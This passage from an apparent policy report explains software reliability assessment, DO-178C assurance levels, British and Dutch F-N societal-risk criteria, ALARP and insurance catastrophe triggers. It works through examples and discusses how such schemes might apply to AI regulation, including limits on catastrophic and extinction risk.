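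Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that for someone who starts with no other evidence, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. A billion failure-free hours therefore gives only an even chance of a billion more. After a more realistic test of 1,000 hours, the chance of surviving a million more is about 0.1%.

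Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent errors turn up first and the ones that rarely cause errors remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers could apply redundancy to programs as they do to pumps, by having separate teams write three versions and letting the majority decide. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version runs once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail together, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, testers would have to observe the joint failures, which brings back the original problem.

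The limited evidence available suggests that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Some inputs are hard to handle, and programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones.

### Software levels in place of a failure rate

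Aviation authorities largely accept this objection. In 1988 the FAA wrote that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. Authorities therefore decide how carefully software developers must work based on how severe a failure would be, and do not ask them to demonstrate a failure rate.

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that each of the five failure classes has a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union's guidance on using the standard, says that it sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows a developer has met them. The FAA's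 *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

Level A means that developers did the most demanding work, but it does not establish that the software will fail only once in a billion hours. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

Littlewood and Strigini found this unsatisfactory when they considered an earlier edition. If an aircraft's safety depends on a very low failure rate, they argued, that rate must include failures from software and design errors, and following good practice falls far short of showing that the aircraft meets it. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no one has to rely on near-perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear power took a similar approach by barring safety analysts from assuming that any software, however good,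 would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Daniels and Tudor answer that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. This record is strong evidence that the process works well overall, but it doesn't establish a rate of one in a billion for any particular program. More than 27,000 commercial jets were flying when they wrote. At 3,000 hours a year each, a fleet of that size would take about 37 years to fly 3 billion hours, and those hours are divided among many programs and versions.

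The record also leaves out failures in which software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. A developer can meet every Level A objective and still produce a dangerous system this way. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. One contributing factor was a requirement that some of its braking devices deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed braking. Daniels and Tudor count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as failures of the same kind, and call requirements the weak link in aviation software.

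Regulators also disagree about how far to trust the development process alone. Daniels and Tudor report that at a meeting one of them attended, EASA said it would not accept careful development as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. EASA has promoted separately written versions of the software as an extra protection. Daniels and Tudor doubt that the research supports this approach and put more faith in mathematical proof that software meets its requirements.

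### The case for using the scheme on AI

The part of the scheme most worth copying is that the maker classifies failures before judging the design. Early in a project, the maker lists the functions of the aircraft and its systems, works out what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and assigns each failure condition to a class. This functional hazard assessment does not depend on the details of the design or on how likely each failure is. The class then determines the allowed probability, the software level and the depth of analysis, and the maker judges the design against them.

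The order matters because a company that has already built something has a reason to choose a limit it can meet. An AI developer who sets a threshold after testing a model may be tempted to put it just above what the model can do, or to decide that the harm isn't so severe after all. If the developer had classified the harm beforehand and a regulator had agreed, its main option would be to make the harm rarer. Aviation manufacturers update their assessments as a design develops, so the class can change, but the FAA expects them to coordinate with it early, which makes a convenient change harder to hide.

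Suppose a developer plans to sell an AI agent that operates switches on a regional power grid. A wrong sequence of commands could cause a long blackout and kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. That makes the failure condition catastrophic, regardless of which model the developer uses or how well it performs in tests. The developer would then have to meet a probability limit, although it is unclear what should replace the flight hour for AI.

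Under aviation's single-failure rule, the developer also could not rely on the agent's training alone to prevent the blackout. It would need a second safeguard, such as a program that checks each command. If that program used the same underlying model as the agent, it might make the same mistakes on the same inputs, so the two would count as one safeguard unless the developer could show that they fail independently.

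Regulators could also set the limit as the British did, by starting with a total and dividing it. If they tolerated one AI catastrophe per century and identified 20 ways one could happen, each would get a limit of once in 2,000 years. They would then have to divide each limit among developers, or the total would grow with every new company. Aviation's limit per flight hour has this weakness, because twice as much flying allows twice as many accidents.

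Two parts of the scheme would be harder to apply to AI. The British began with a record of accidents, but AI regulators would have to choose their total without a comparable one. The grid agent's developer also couldn't use aviation's way around the testing problem, because DO-178C relies on checking software against written requirements, and nobody can write down everything a large neural network should do. Regulators could take a more cautious approach, based on the British nuclear guidelines, and cap the reliability a developer may claim for the model at one failure in 10,000 demands, or at a higher failure rate. They could then require simpler equipment to provide the rest of the protection, such as relays that block dangerous switching whatever the agent commands.

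## F-N curves and the British limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years

A chemical works may have dozens of possible accidents, which could kill anywhere from one worker to much of a nearby town. A single class for the worst of them, as in aviation, would hide these differences, so British and Dutch regulators draw an F-N curve instead of a single severity line. The curve plots F, the expected number of accidents per year at a site that kill at least N people, against N. Both scales are logarithmic.

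### Why regulators draw a curve

A hazardous site can meet limits on the risk to each person, such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, even if one accident there would kill many people. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant, where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper's risk is very small because they spend so little time there, but a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people. Specialists call the risk of many deaths from one accident "societal risk".

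Expected deaths take crowds into account but don't show the size of each accident, as with the two chemical plants compared at the start. The two plants' curves look different on an F-N graph.

F-N curves grew out of nuclear safety. In the 1960s, designers usually planned for the worst accident they considered credible and set aside anything worse. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected in 1967 that no logical test separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed considering accidents of every size, and plotted how often each might happen against how much radioactive iodine it would release. He drew his limit as a sloping line across the graph, so that larger releases had to be rarer. Later analysts plotted deaths instead of iodine.

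### Building a curve

Suppose a fuel and chemical depot beside a town has three possible accidents. Engineers estimate the frequency of each by taking the rate of equipment failure from past records and multiplying it by the probability that a failure leads to the accident. If a tank ruptures once in 1,000 years on average, and the escaping vapour has a 10% chance of exploding near homes, the frequency of the explosion is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year.

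| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| Explosion | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Toxic gas release | 300 | 0.000005 | 0.0015 |
| Total | | | 0.008 |

To find F for a given N, an analyst adds up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least N people.

| N | Accidents that count | F per year | About once in |
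|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | All three | 0.0003 + 0.0001 + 0.000005 = 0.000405 | 2,500 years |
| 6 to 50 | Explosion and gas release | 0.0001 + 0.000005 = 0.000105 | 9,500 years |
| 51 to 300 | Gas release | 0.000005 | 200,000 years |
| Over 300 | None | 0 | Never |

On a graph, these values form a staircase that descends to the right. A real site may have hundreds of scenarios, so the steps are small and the staircase looks like a curve.

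Adding up F for every N on the curve gives the expected deaths, because an accident that kills 50 people counts once at each N from 1 to 50, or 50 times in all. For the depot, the sum is 5 × 0.000405 + 45 × 0.000105 + 250 × 0.000005 = 0.008, the same total as before.

Because F is the sum of the frequencies, an F-N curve also avoids the hazard-splitting loophole in the US military's matrix. If the depot's owner divides the explosion into ten causes, each with a frequency of 0.00001, F does not change.

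### How Canvey Island became the benchmark

A curve describes a site's risk, but a regulator also needs a criterion line to compare it with. Britain's line came from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived close to large industrial installations. HSE published studies of the danger in 1978 and 1981. Parliament discussed them and, after improvements at the installations, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

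A government advisory committee used Canvey as its benchmark for other ports in a 1991 study of the transport of dangerous goods. According to HSE, the committee applied Canvey's limit to every port, regardless of how much dangerous cargo it handled. It also multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of cargo by each port's tonnage to get a "scrutiny level", the risk at which the port deserved special study. A port with a tenth of Canvey's cargo would therefore attract scrutiny at a tenth of Canvey's risk. The committee calculated a scrutiny level for Britain as a whole too, but could not agree on what national level of risk would be intolerable.

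HSE's accounts of the Canvey figure do not match. In 1992 it put the just-tolerable point at 500 deaths once in 5,000 years. In 2001 it again traced its limit to Canvey but set it at 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, without explaining the lower number. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the 2001 limit allows 500 deaths only once in 50,000 years, which is ten times as strict as the 1992 point. The number may be lower because the Canvey studies covered several companies' installations, whereas the 2001 limit usually applies to one company's site.

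Whichever number is right, the limit came from a political decision about one existing industrial area, not from a measurement of how much risk the public would accept. In its favour, the Canvey studies had gone through public inquiries and parliamentary debate, scrutiny that few safety limits receive. HSE wrote in 1992 that it saw little serious challenge to this line of work, except sometimes from industry over cost.

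### What the British criterion covers

Under the 2001 criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 (0.0002) a year. The criterion applies to the total risk from "a single major industrial activity". HSE's examples include all the chemical plant and storage that one company controls in one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

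The result depends on which sites are assessed together. If two neighbouring companies could each have a 50-death accident once in 6,000 years, both would meet the limit, although the people living between them might face such an accident once in 3,000 years.

HSE meant the criterion particularly for situations where there was some choice about accepting the hazard, such as deciding whether a chemical complex should keep operating next to a housing estate. It used different tests for proposed housing, because refusing permission for new homes costs much less than altering an existing plant. HSE normally advised against a significant housing development if a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year.

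HSE also warned that its criteria for multiple deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations. They may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports crowd.

Taken literally, the criterion is a single point. It sets no limit on accidents that kill 49 people, however frequent they are. Others have therefore extended it into a line, including HSE's own specialists. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* told inspectors how to assess sites that come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. It assumed a line through the point with a slope of −1, which means that the permitted frequency falls by a factor of ten whenever the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten:

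F = 0.01 ÷ N

The limit is then once in 1,000 years for accidents that kill at least 10 people, once in 5,000 years for 50, and once in 100,000 years for 1,000. Dutch regulators use a steeper line, which is stricter for large accidents.

### Testing the depot

The depot's curve is a staircase and the criterion line slopes downwards, so the curve comes closest to the line at the right-hand end of each step. Only those three points need checking.

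| N | Depot's F | Criterion line (0.01 ÷ N) | Depot's F as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000405 | 0.002 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.000105 | 0.0002 | 53% |
| 300 | 0.000005 | 0.000033 | 15% |

The depot passes both HSE's single point and the extended line. The explosion brings it closest to failing, although the gas release would kill six times as many people. If the explosion were twice as frequent, F at 50 deaths would be 0.000205 and the depot would fail.

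This margin is smaller than the likely error in the estimates. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE told its inspectors that an estimated accident frequency may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion is ten times as frequent as the engineers estimate, the depot's risk is five times the limit. HSE asks for cautious estimates partly for this reason.

Full risk assessments are slow and expensive, so HSE also gave inspectors a rougher test based on expected deaths. HSE converted the criterion line into a single value of 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. Adding up 0.01 ÷ N for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives the same figure. The depot's 0.008 expected deaths a year is about a tenth of that.

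### The three regions and ALARP

The depot's owner may still have to do more even if the depot passes the limit. HSE's framework has three regions, and the criterion line only marks the border of the worst one. HSE first published the framework in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

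In the unacceptable region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. In the broadly acceptable region, risks are so low that people treat them as trivial, and HSE does not usually ask operators to reduce them further. The upper limit of this region for an individual is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, which in 1992 was about the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The tolerable region lies between the other two, and there the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

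For societal risk, HSE's inspectors placed the lower boundary 100 times below the criterion line, at F = 0.0001 ÷ N. The committee that studied dangerous cargo had set its limit ten times higher than the criterion line and its "negligible" level 1,000 times below that limit, so the two lower boundaries are the same. The depot's curve is above this boundary at all three places and below the criterion line, so its risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

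HSE expects every site to follow established good practice, whatever the calculated risk. The operator then looks for further measures and applies the test of gross disproportion to each one. HSE never defined "gross" exactly, but it gave inspectors a rough scale. Near the broadly acceptable region, an operator could refuse a measure only if its cost was more than the benefit, and possibly more than twice the benefit. At the unacceptable boundary, the cost had to be at least ten times the benefit.

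Suppose a new shut-off system would halve the frequency of the depot's explosion and cost £400,000. It would prevent 50 × 0.00005 = 0.0025 expected deaths a year, or 0.05 over 20 years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £82,500, excluding property damage and other savings. The cost is nearly five times the benefit. If the depot's risk were close to the broadly acceptable level, its owner could refuse to pay. But the explosion's frequency is about half the limit for 50 deaths, which puts the depot much closer to the upper boundary, so an inspector would have good grounds to insist on the system.

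Most of HSE's decisions are of this kind. It has banned few activities, and it says its upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers had a risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

If a severity line or criterion line is the only rule, an operator just below it has no reason to improve. ALARP requires the operator to keep looking for affordable improvements, and to look again when technology changes. Its weakness is that it depends on judgement, because neither HSE nor the courts have fixed the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

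### The sites above the line

From 1999, the COMAH Regulations required operators of the most hazardous sites to report how likely major accidents were, how far the effects might reach and how many people they could affect. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around every COMAH site. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites, or 3–4%, exceeded the criterion. HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) gives a figure of about 55 sites likely to need new policies.

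HSE did not close these sites or force their operators to reduce the risk based on the criterion alone. Its guidance to COMAH inspectors stated that the policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". A risk is purely societal if no individual faces a high risk but one accident could kill many people. The guidance expressed HSE's hope that operators would voluntarily adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures, and make larger improvements when they replaced old equipment.

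The guidance also called the region above the line "uncomfortably high", whereas HSE had called it "intolerable" in 2001. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the enforcement policy explains the change. It would be odd to call a risk intolerable while allowing it to continue at around 50 sites.

In 2007 HSE consulted the public on giving the criterion more force by using societal risk to decide what safety measures a site needs and what may be built nearby. HSE's planning advice took account of the people a new development would bring, but not those already living around the site. A town could therefore approve one small development after another, each adding little risk, until an accident could kill far more people than when the plant opened. An explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, which injured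 more than 40 people, had made the question more urgent.

A large majority of respondents supported the idea, and ministers agreed that HSE should work on putting it into practice. HSE ran trials with three local planning authorities, whose areas contained seven major-hazard sites, and hoped to bring in the new approach in 2010/11. One difficulty O'Donnell describes is that more restrictions near hazardous sites would leave less land for housing and business. Another is that HSE had to assume each site held all the dangerous material its permit allowed, even if it normally held less, and companies were reluctant to give up the spare allowance.

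Stanley and colleagues reported that by 2018 there was still no agreement to use local societal risk in planning decisions, although in their experience it had influenced some cases involving schools or hospitals. The chemical industry had argued that overly strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage abroad.

### The criterion's standing now

The criterion has never been law, but it has become the standard reference for British industry. Stanley and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, say that COMAH sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's.

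But companies often apply this criterion badly. It covers all the accidents at a site, while engineers usually need a target for one accident at a time. They commonly assume that the site has ten similar accidents and give each a tenth of the total, much as British aviation regulators divided their limit among 100 failure conditions. Stanley and colleagues find that companies often confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group, and that similar sites sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude. These errors can leave one plant with too little protection and another with an expensive safety system it doesn't need.

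In its current account of how it regulates, HSE says that the framework's principles "have not altered and are still relied on by HSE", though it adds that the framework is not guidance for companies. In June 2025, HSE (2025) said it was republishing the framework as web pages without intending to change its principles, and was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors. It has since marked as withdrawn both notes on how inspectors should apply the framework to major hazards, including the one that extended the single point into a line.

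## The Dutch limit and the dispute over how much worse large accidents are

Dutch regulators gave their line for hazardous sites a steeper slope than the British one. It starts at accidents that kill 10 people:

F = 0.001 ÷ N²

Under the Dutch limit, a tenfold increase in deaths reduces the permitted frequency by a factor of a hundred, compared with a factor of ten in Britain. The gap between the two limits therefore grows with the size of the accident.

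| Deaths (N) | British line | Dutch line | How many times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | 100 |
| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years | 500 |
| 300 | Once in 30,000 years | Once in 90 million years | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 billion years | 10,000 |

The depot beside the town, which met the British limit, fails the Dutch one. At 50 deaths, its F is 0.000105 a year, about 260 times the limit of 0.0000004. At 300 deaths, its F is 0.000005, about 450 times the limit of 0.000000011.

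The slope also changes which accident matters most. The explosion brought the depot closest to failing the British limit, but the toxic gas release is the bigger problem under the Dutch one. The £400,000 shut-off system would halve the explosion's frequency, but it would leave the depot nearly 140 times over the Dutch limit at 50 deaths and would not reduce the risk from the gas release.

### How a line for filling stations came to cover chemical plants

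*Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history covering 1970 to 1990, describes a public debate in 1975 over whether to let huge tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour. Some people predicted explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb, which created a demand for figures. The country was also short of land, so homes and factories stood close together.

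A study of six installations in the industrial area around Rotterdam followed, and its report was published in 1981. The Dutch risk analyst Ben Ale recalls in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014) that the potential for disaster turned out to be high even compared with flooding. Industry did not want this widely known, and the results on societal risk stayed secret for about five years.

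Regulators first set the limit for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a car fuel. According to *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), they later applied it to every site under the Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial accidents. A large chemical complex got the same limit as a filling station, although the cost of making them safer differs greatly. The Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid) in neighbouring Belgium uses the same formula in its permit guidance.

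### Legal weight, and what changed in 2024

Dutch law sets a binding limit on the risk to an individual. Authorities must refuse a permit if it would leave homes, schools or hospitals where a person's risk of death from the site exceeds 1 in a million a year. The line for societal risk was never binding. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a guide from the Dutch institute for public safety, describes it as a value for orientation, not a hard legal standard.

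An authority could therefore allow a site above the line if it gave reasons. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, authorities also had to justify the risk from sites below the line. Similarly, in Britain, an operator who meets the limit must still show that the risk is ALARP.

Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that risk estimates for industrial sites varied by orders of magnitude depending on the analyst's judgement and choice of model. The government responded by prescribing a single model, which made sites easier to compare but left less room to account for information about a particular site.

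The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, keeps the limit on individual risk but no longer prescribes an F-N curve. The Act replaces the test of societal risk with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. A municipal notice in the official Gemeenteblad (2024) defines such an area as one where people indoors are not sufficiently protected without extra measures. Planners who want to build homes there have to consider which measures are needed.

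Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. But the definition of an attention area depends on how far an accident's effects would reach, not on how often it might happen. Dutch practice has therefore moved some way towards the methods that Jongejan attributes to Germany, where regulators judged sites by reference accidents. However, Provincie Zuid-Holland, the province that includes Rotterdam, still defines societal risk and sets the orientation value in its own policy rules under the new Act.

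### Are 100 deaths in one accident worse than 100 separate deaths?

With a slope of −1, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each, and with the Dutch slope of −2, it counts as much as 10,000 such accidents.

People who favour the steeper slope argue that a large accident causes harm that the death toll doesn't measure. Jongejan cites the argument that larger accidents increasingly damage a community's ability to function socially and economically. The Chernobyl disaster forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and abruptly halted the growth of nuclear power. Even a much smaller accident, such as an explosion at one LPG station, could frighten people who live near any other LPG station.

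There is also a statistical argument. Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed a national limit that adds the expected deaths per year to three times the standard deviation, a measure of how far the yearly toll tends to stray from its average. Rare, large accidents have a small average and a large standard deviation. Suppose each of 1,000 sites has a probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national toll is then about n × √(1,000p), which is so much larger than the average that one can ignore the average. If the national limit is 3, the calculation is:

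3 × n × √(1,000p) ≤ 3, so p ≤ 0.001 ÷ n²

This is exactly the Dutch line. The derivation supports the slope more strongly than it supports the 0.001. The limit of 3 comes from a "policy factor" of 0.03, which reflects how voluntary and beneficial an activity is. TU Delft lists a factor of 0.01 for factories and LPG stations, which would make the line nine times stricter.

The Dutch government has not always given large accidents extra weight. Jongejan pointed out in 2008 that its cost-benefit analyses for dikes counted every death equally. If one death is valued at €1 million, 100 deaths in a flood are valued at €100 million. Under a rule that squares the number of deaths, they would be valued at €10 billion and could dominate decisions about how high to build the dikes.

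Jonkman and colleagues applied the industrial formula to floods and calculated what number would have to replace 0.001 for each dike-protected area to just pass. For IJsselmonde, an island by Rotterdam, the number was 150, which is 150,000 times the allowance for a chemical plant. Jongejan notes that a higher flood risk may be reasonable if it costs more to reduce. That can justify a higher limit, but it isn't a reason to give deaths in large floods no extra weight when deaths in large explosions get it. According to TU Delft, the designers of the new flood standards that came into force in 2017 considered individual and societal risk as well as costs.

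Squaring the number of deaths also has implications that few people would accept. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj calculates them using a value of 7 million Swiss francs per death. To justify squaring, an accident that kills 100 people would have to do about 69 billion francs of harm on top of the deaths. For 1,000 deaths, the extra harm would have to be nearly 7 trillion francs, while the world economy produces less than 100 trillion a year.

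This matters when money for safety is limited. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two measures. The first prevents an accident that would kill 100 people and happen once in 1,000 years on average. The second prevents five accidents a year that would each kill one person. The second saves 50 times as many lives on average, but a government that squared the number of deaths in each accident would choose the first.

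Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm of large accidents and adding it to the deaths, which seems the better approach. Supporters of a steep slope are right that evacuations, ruined towns and public fear count as harm, but they have no evidence that these harms grow with the square of the death toll. Høj's approach still requires putting deaths and other harms on one scale, usually money, and Ale objects to that. Valuing people by their earnings, for example, gives pensioners and the unemployed little value. But a criterion line doesn't avoid this problem, because its slope also sets a relative value on lives.

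### The objection from Evans and Verlander

A more basic criticism applies to criterion lines of any slope. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Whether a site passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line.

Two invented sites show what can go wrong under the Dutch limit.

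| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible accidents | One, which would kill 100 people | Many, which would kill from 10 to 1,000 people |
| F | 0.00000011 a year | Just under the line at every N from 10 to 1,000 |
| Result | Fails by 10% | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.000011 | 0.00019 |

Site B passes although its expected deaths are about 18 times as high as site A's. If we square the number of deaths in each accident before multiplying by its frequency, so that deaths in large accidents count for more, site B is still about nine times as bad. The line therefore conflicts even with the view of large accidents that its slope is supposed to express.

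Høj finds the same fault in a line with a slope of −1. A site with only one possible accident, which exactly meets the British line, has 0.01 expected deaths a year. A site that touches the line at every N from 1 to 1,000 has 0.075, or 7.5 times as many, yet both sites are equally acceptable under that line.

The charge of inconsistency is that two systems can look safer when a regulator assesses them together than when it assesses each alone. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the line F = 1 ÷ N. One system kills 10 people once in ten years, and another kills 100 people once in a century. Each exactly meets the limit, so the two together should exactly meet a limit twice as high. But their combined frequency of accidents killing 10 or more people is 0.11 a year, and the doubled limit is 0.2, so the pair passes with 45% of the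 allowance to spare, although neither system has become safer.

Companies could exploit this kind of inconsistency. Jongejan says that moving flights from one airline to another, or dividing a large plant among several smaller companies, can change whether a regulator finds the risk acceptable. The Dutch limit on individual risk used to discourage dividing plants because it protected people at neighbouring plants, but the government dropped that protection in 2004.

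Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a total. An analyst would decide how bad each size of accident is, multiply that by its frequency, add up the results and prefer the option with the lowest total. This works with any view of large accidents, including one that gives them extra weight. It still requires good estimates, and *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* (Bedford, 2013) names large uncertainty about the curves as one of the main obstacles to ranking them.

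Jongejan accepts that F-N lines are hard to reconcile with rational choice theory. Suppose a regulator weights each accident by the square of the number of deaths, and finds a site barely acceptable if it has an accident that kills 10 people once in 100 years and one that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. The two accidents contribute equally to the weighted total, so if the owner eliminates the larger one, the regulator should be willing to accept the smaller one twice as often. An F-N line drawn through the site's original curve would allow the smaller accident to become only 1% more frequent.

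Jongejan still defends the lines as practical tools for roughly balancing safety against other interests. Regulators also rarely rely on them alone. In Britain, site B's owner would have to show that its risk was ALARP, and a Dutch authority would have had to justify the risk even though it was below the line. And no sensible regulator would close site A over a 10% excess when the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. These replies are good as long as regulators apply the other tests, because using the line alone would lead them to approve the more dangerous site and reject the safer one.

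### The case for F-N curves for AI

The state laws on AI use single cutoffs, such as 50 deaths. Suppose one AI model could help someone kill 60 people, and another could help someone start a pandemic that kills a million. Both are over the cutoff. If the developers expect the first event once in 100 years and the second once in 10,000 years, an F-N graph shows how different they are. (Whether anyone can estimate such frequencies well enough is a separate question.)

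| | 60 deaths, once in 100 years | 1 million deaths, once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.6 | 100 |
| Times over the British line | 60 | 10,000 |
| Times over the Dutch line | 36,000 | 100 billion |

All three measures rank the pandemic as worse, but by very different amounts. A regulator who drew a line for AI would have to choose its slope and defend that choice in public, whereas one who set a single cutoff wouldn't have to decide how much worse larger harms are. A line would also prevent a developer from making its risk look smaller by listing each route to harm separately, as a team can with the military's matrix.

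The regulator would also have to divide the permitted risk among developers. For dangerous cargo on Dutch roads, Jongejan suggests setting one national line and dividing it among routes according to how much cargo each carries. In one example the national line is 1.5 ÷ N², and a route with 36% of the cargo gets 0.54 ÷ N². An AI regulator could use each developer's share of users or computing power, but neither is as closely related to danger as tonnes of chlorine are.

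### Extending the lines to human extinction

Some people worry that AI could kill everyone, and on paper one can extend both lines to 8 billion deaths:

British line: 0.01 ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year

Dutch line: 0.001 ÷ (8 billion)² = 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

The British frequency is about once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch frequency is 80 billion times lower.

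Nobody could show that an AI system met either limit. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. By the rule engineers use for software tests with no failures, even that record shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below about 1 in 100,000.

The lines also have little authority so far beyond the accident sizes for which regulators drew them. HSE based its line on a single point at 50 deaths, and 8 billion deaths is 160 million times as many. Over that range, changing the slope from −1 to −1.1 through the same point would cut the limit for extinction by a factor of more than six, though the two slopes would be hard to tell apart at an ordinary chemical plant.

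The usual reasons for a steep slope don't apply to extinction either. A large accident does extra harm partly because it frightens and disrupts the society that survives it, and extinction leaves no survivors. But extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, a loss that a death count omits. That loss could justify a much stricter limit than the British line gives, but squaring the number of deaths doesn't measure it.

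Limits on individual risk lead to a completely different conclusion. If AI had a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk would also be 1 in a million. HSE regards that level as broadly acceptable, and Dutch law allows it for homes near a factory. Yet the same AI risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year and is 800,000 times what the extended British line allows.

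Neither extended line is meaningful as a pass mark for AI systems, but the British one is still useful as a comparison. Because its slope is −1, extinction once in 800 billion years counts the same as one death per century. Anyone who accepts a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is accepting 8,000 expected deaths a year, and would have to argue that the benefits of AI are worth that.

A regulator could instead add a vertical cutoff to the graph to forbid accidents above a certain size, however rare they are. Jongejan describes this option, though the Dutch line doesn't include it. For AI, such a cutoff would require developers to prove that the chance of extinction is zero, which is impossible.

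*Risk is more than just a number* (1996), a report by the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, offers a more workable approach. The council distinguished routine risks from "strategic" ones, which are wide in scope, long-lasting, poorly understood and important to society. It considered strategic risks, such as climate change, generally unique and unsuited to standard methods. It suggested, among other things, breaking such problems into parts that existing methods can handle and erring on the side of safety where harm is irreversible. AI regulators could use an F-N line for accidents of sizes industry has experience with, and leave the acceptable chance of extinction to a separate political decision.

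## Insurance triggers and government backstops, which define catastrophe by loss

Unlike F-N lines, which limit future accidents, insurers' severity thresholds mainly determine who pays for accidents that have already happened. These thresholds are nearly always amounts of money.

### When a loss becomes a numbered catastrophe

American insurers rely on Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, to declare catastrophes. According to Verisk's *PCS catastrophe global locations*, PCS gives an event a serial number if insured property losses exceed $25 million and the event affects a significant number of policyholders and insurers. A hailstorm that did $30 million of damage to thousands of roofs and cars would count, but a $100 million fire at a single factory would not.

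PCS has to estimate the total before insurers have settled most claims, and Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* explains how. PCS surveys insurers and scales up what they report. It aims to reach companies with at least 70% of the premiums in each affected state. If insurers with 80% of the market report $1 billion of damage to homes, the estimate for the whole market is $1.25 billion. PCS usually publishes its first estimate after about two weeks. For larger events, it generally repeats the survey until two rounds in a row agree, which took four months after Hurricane Irene and about two years after Hurricane Katrina.

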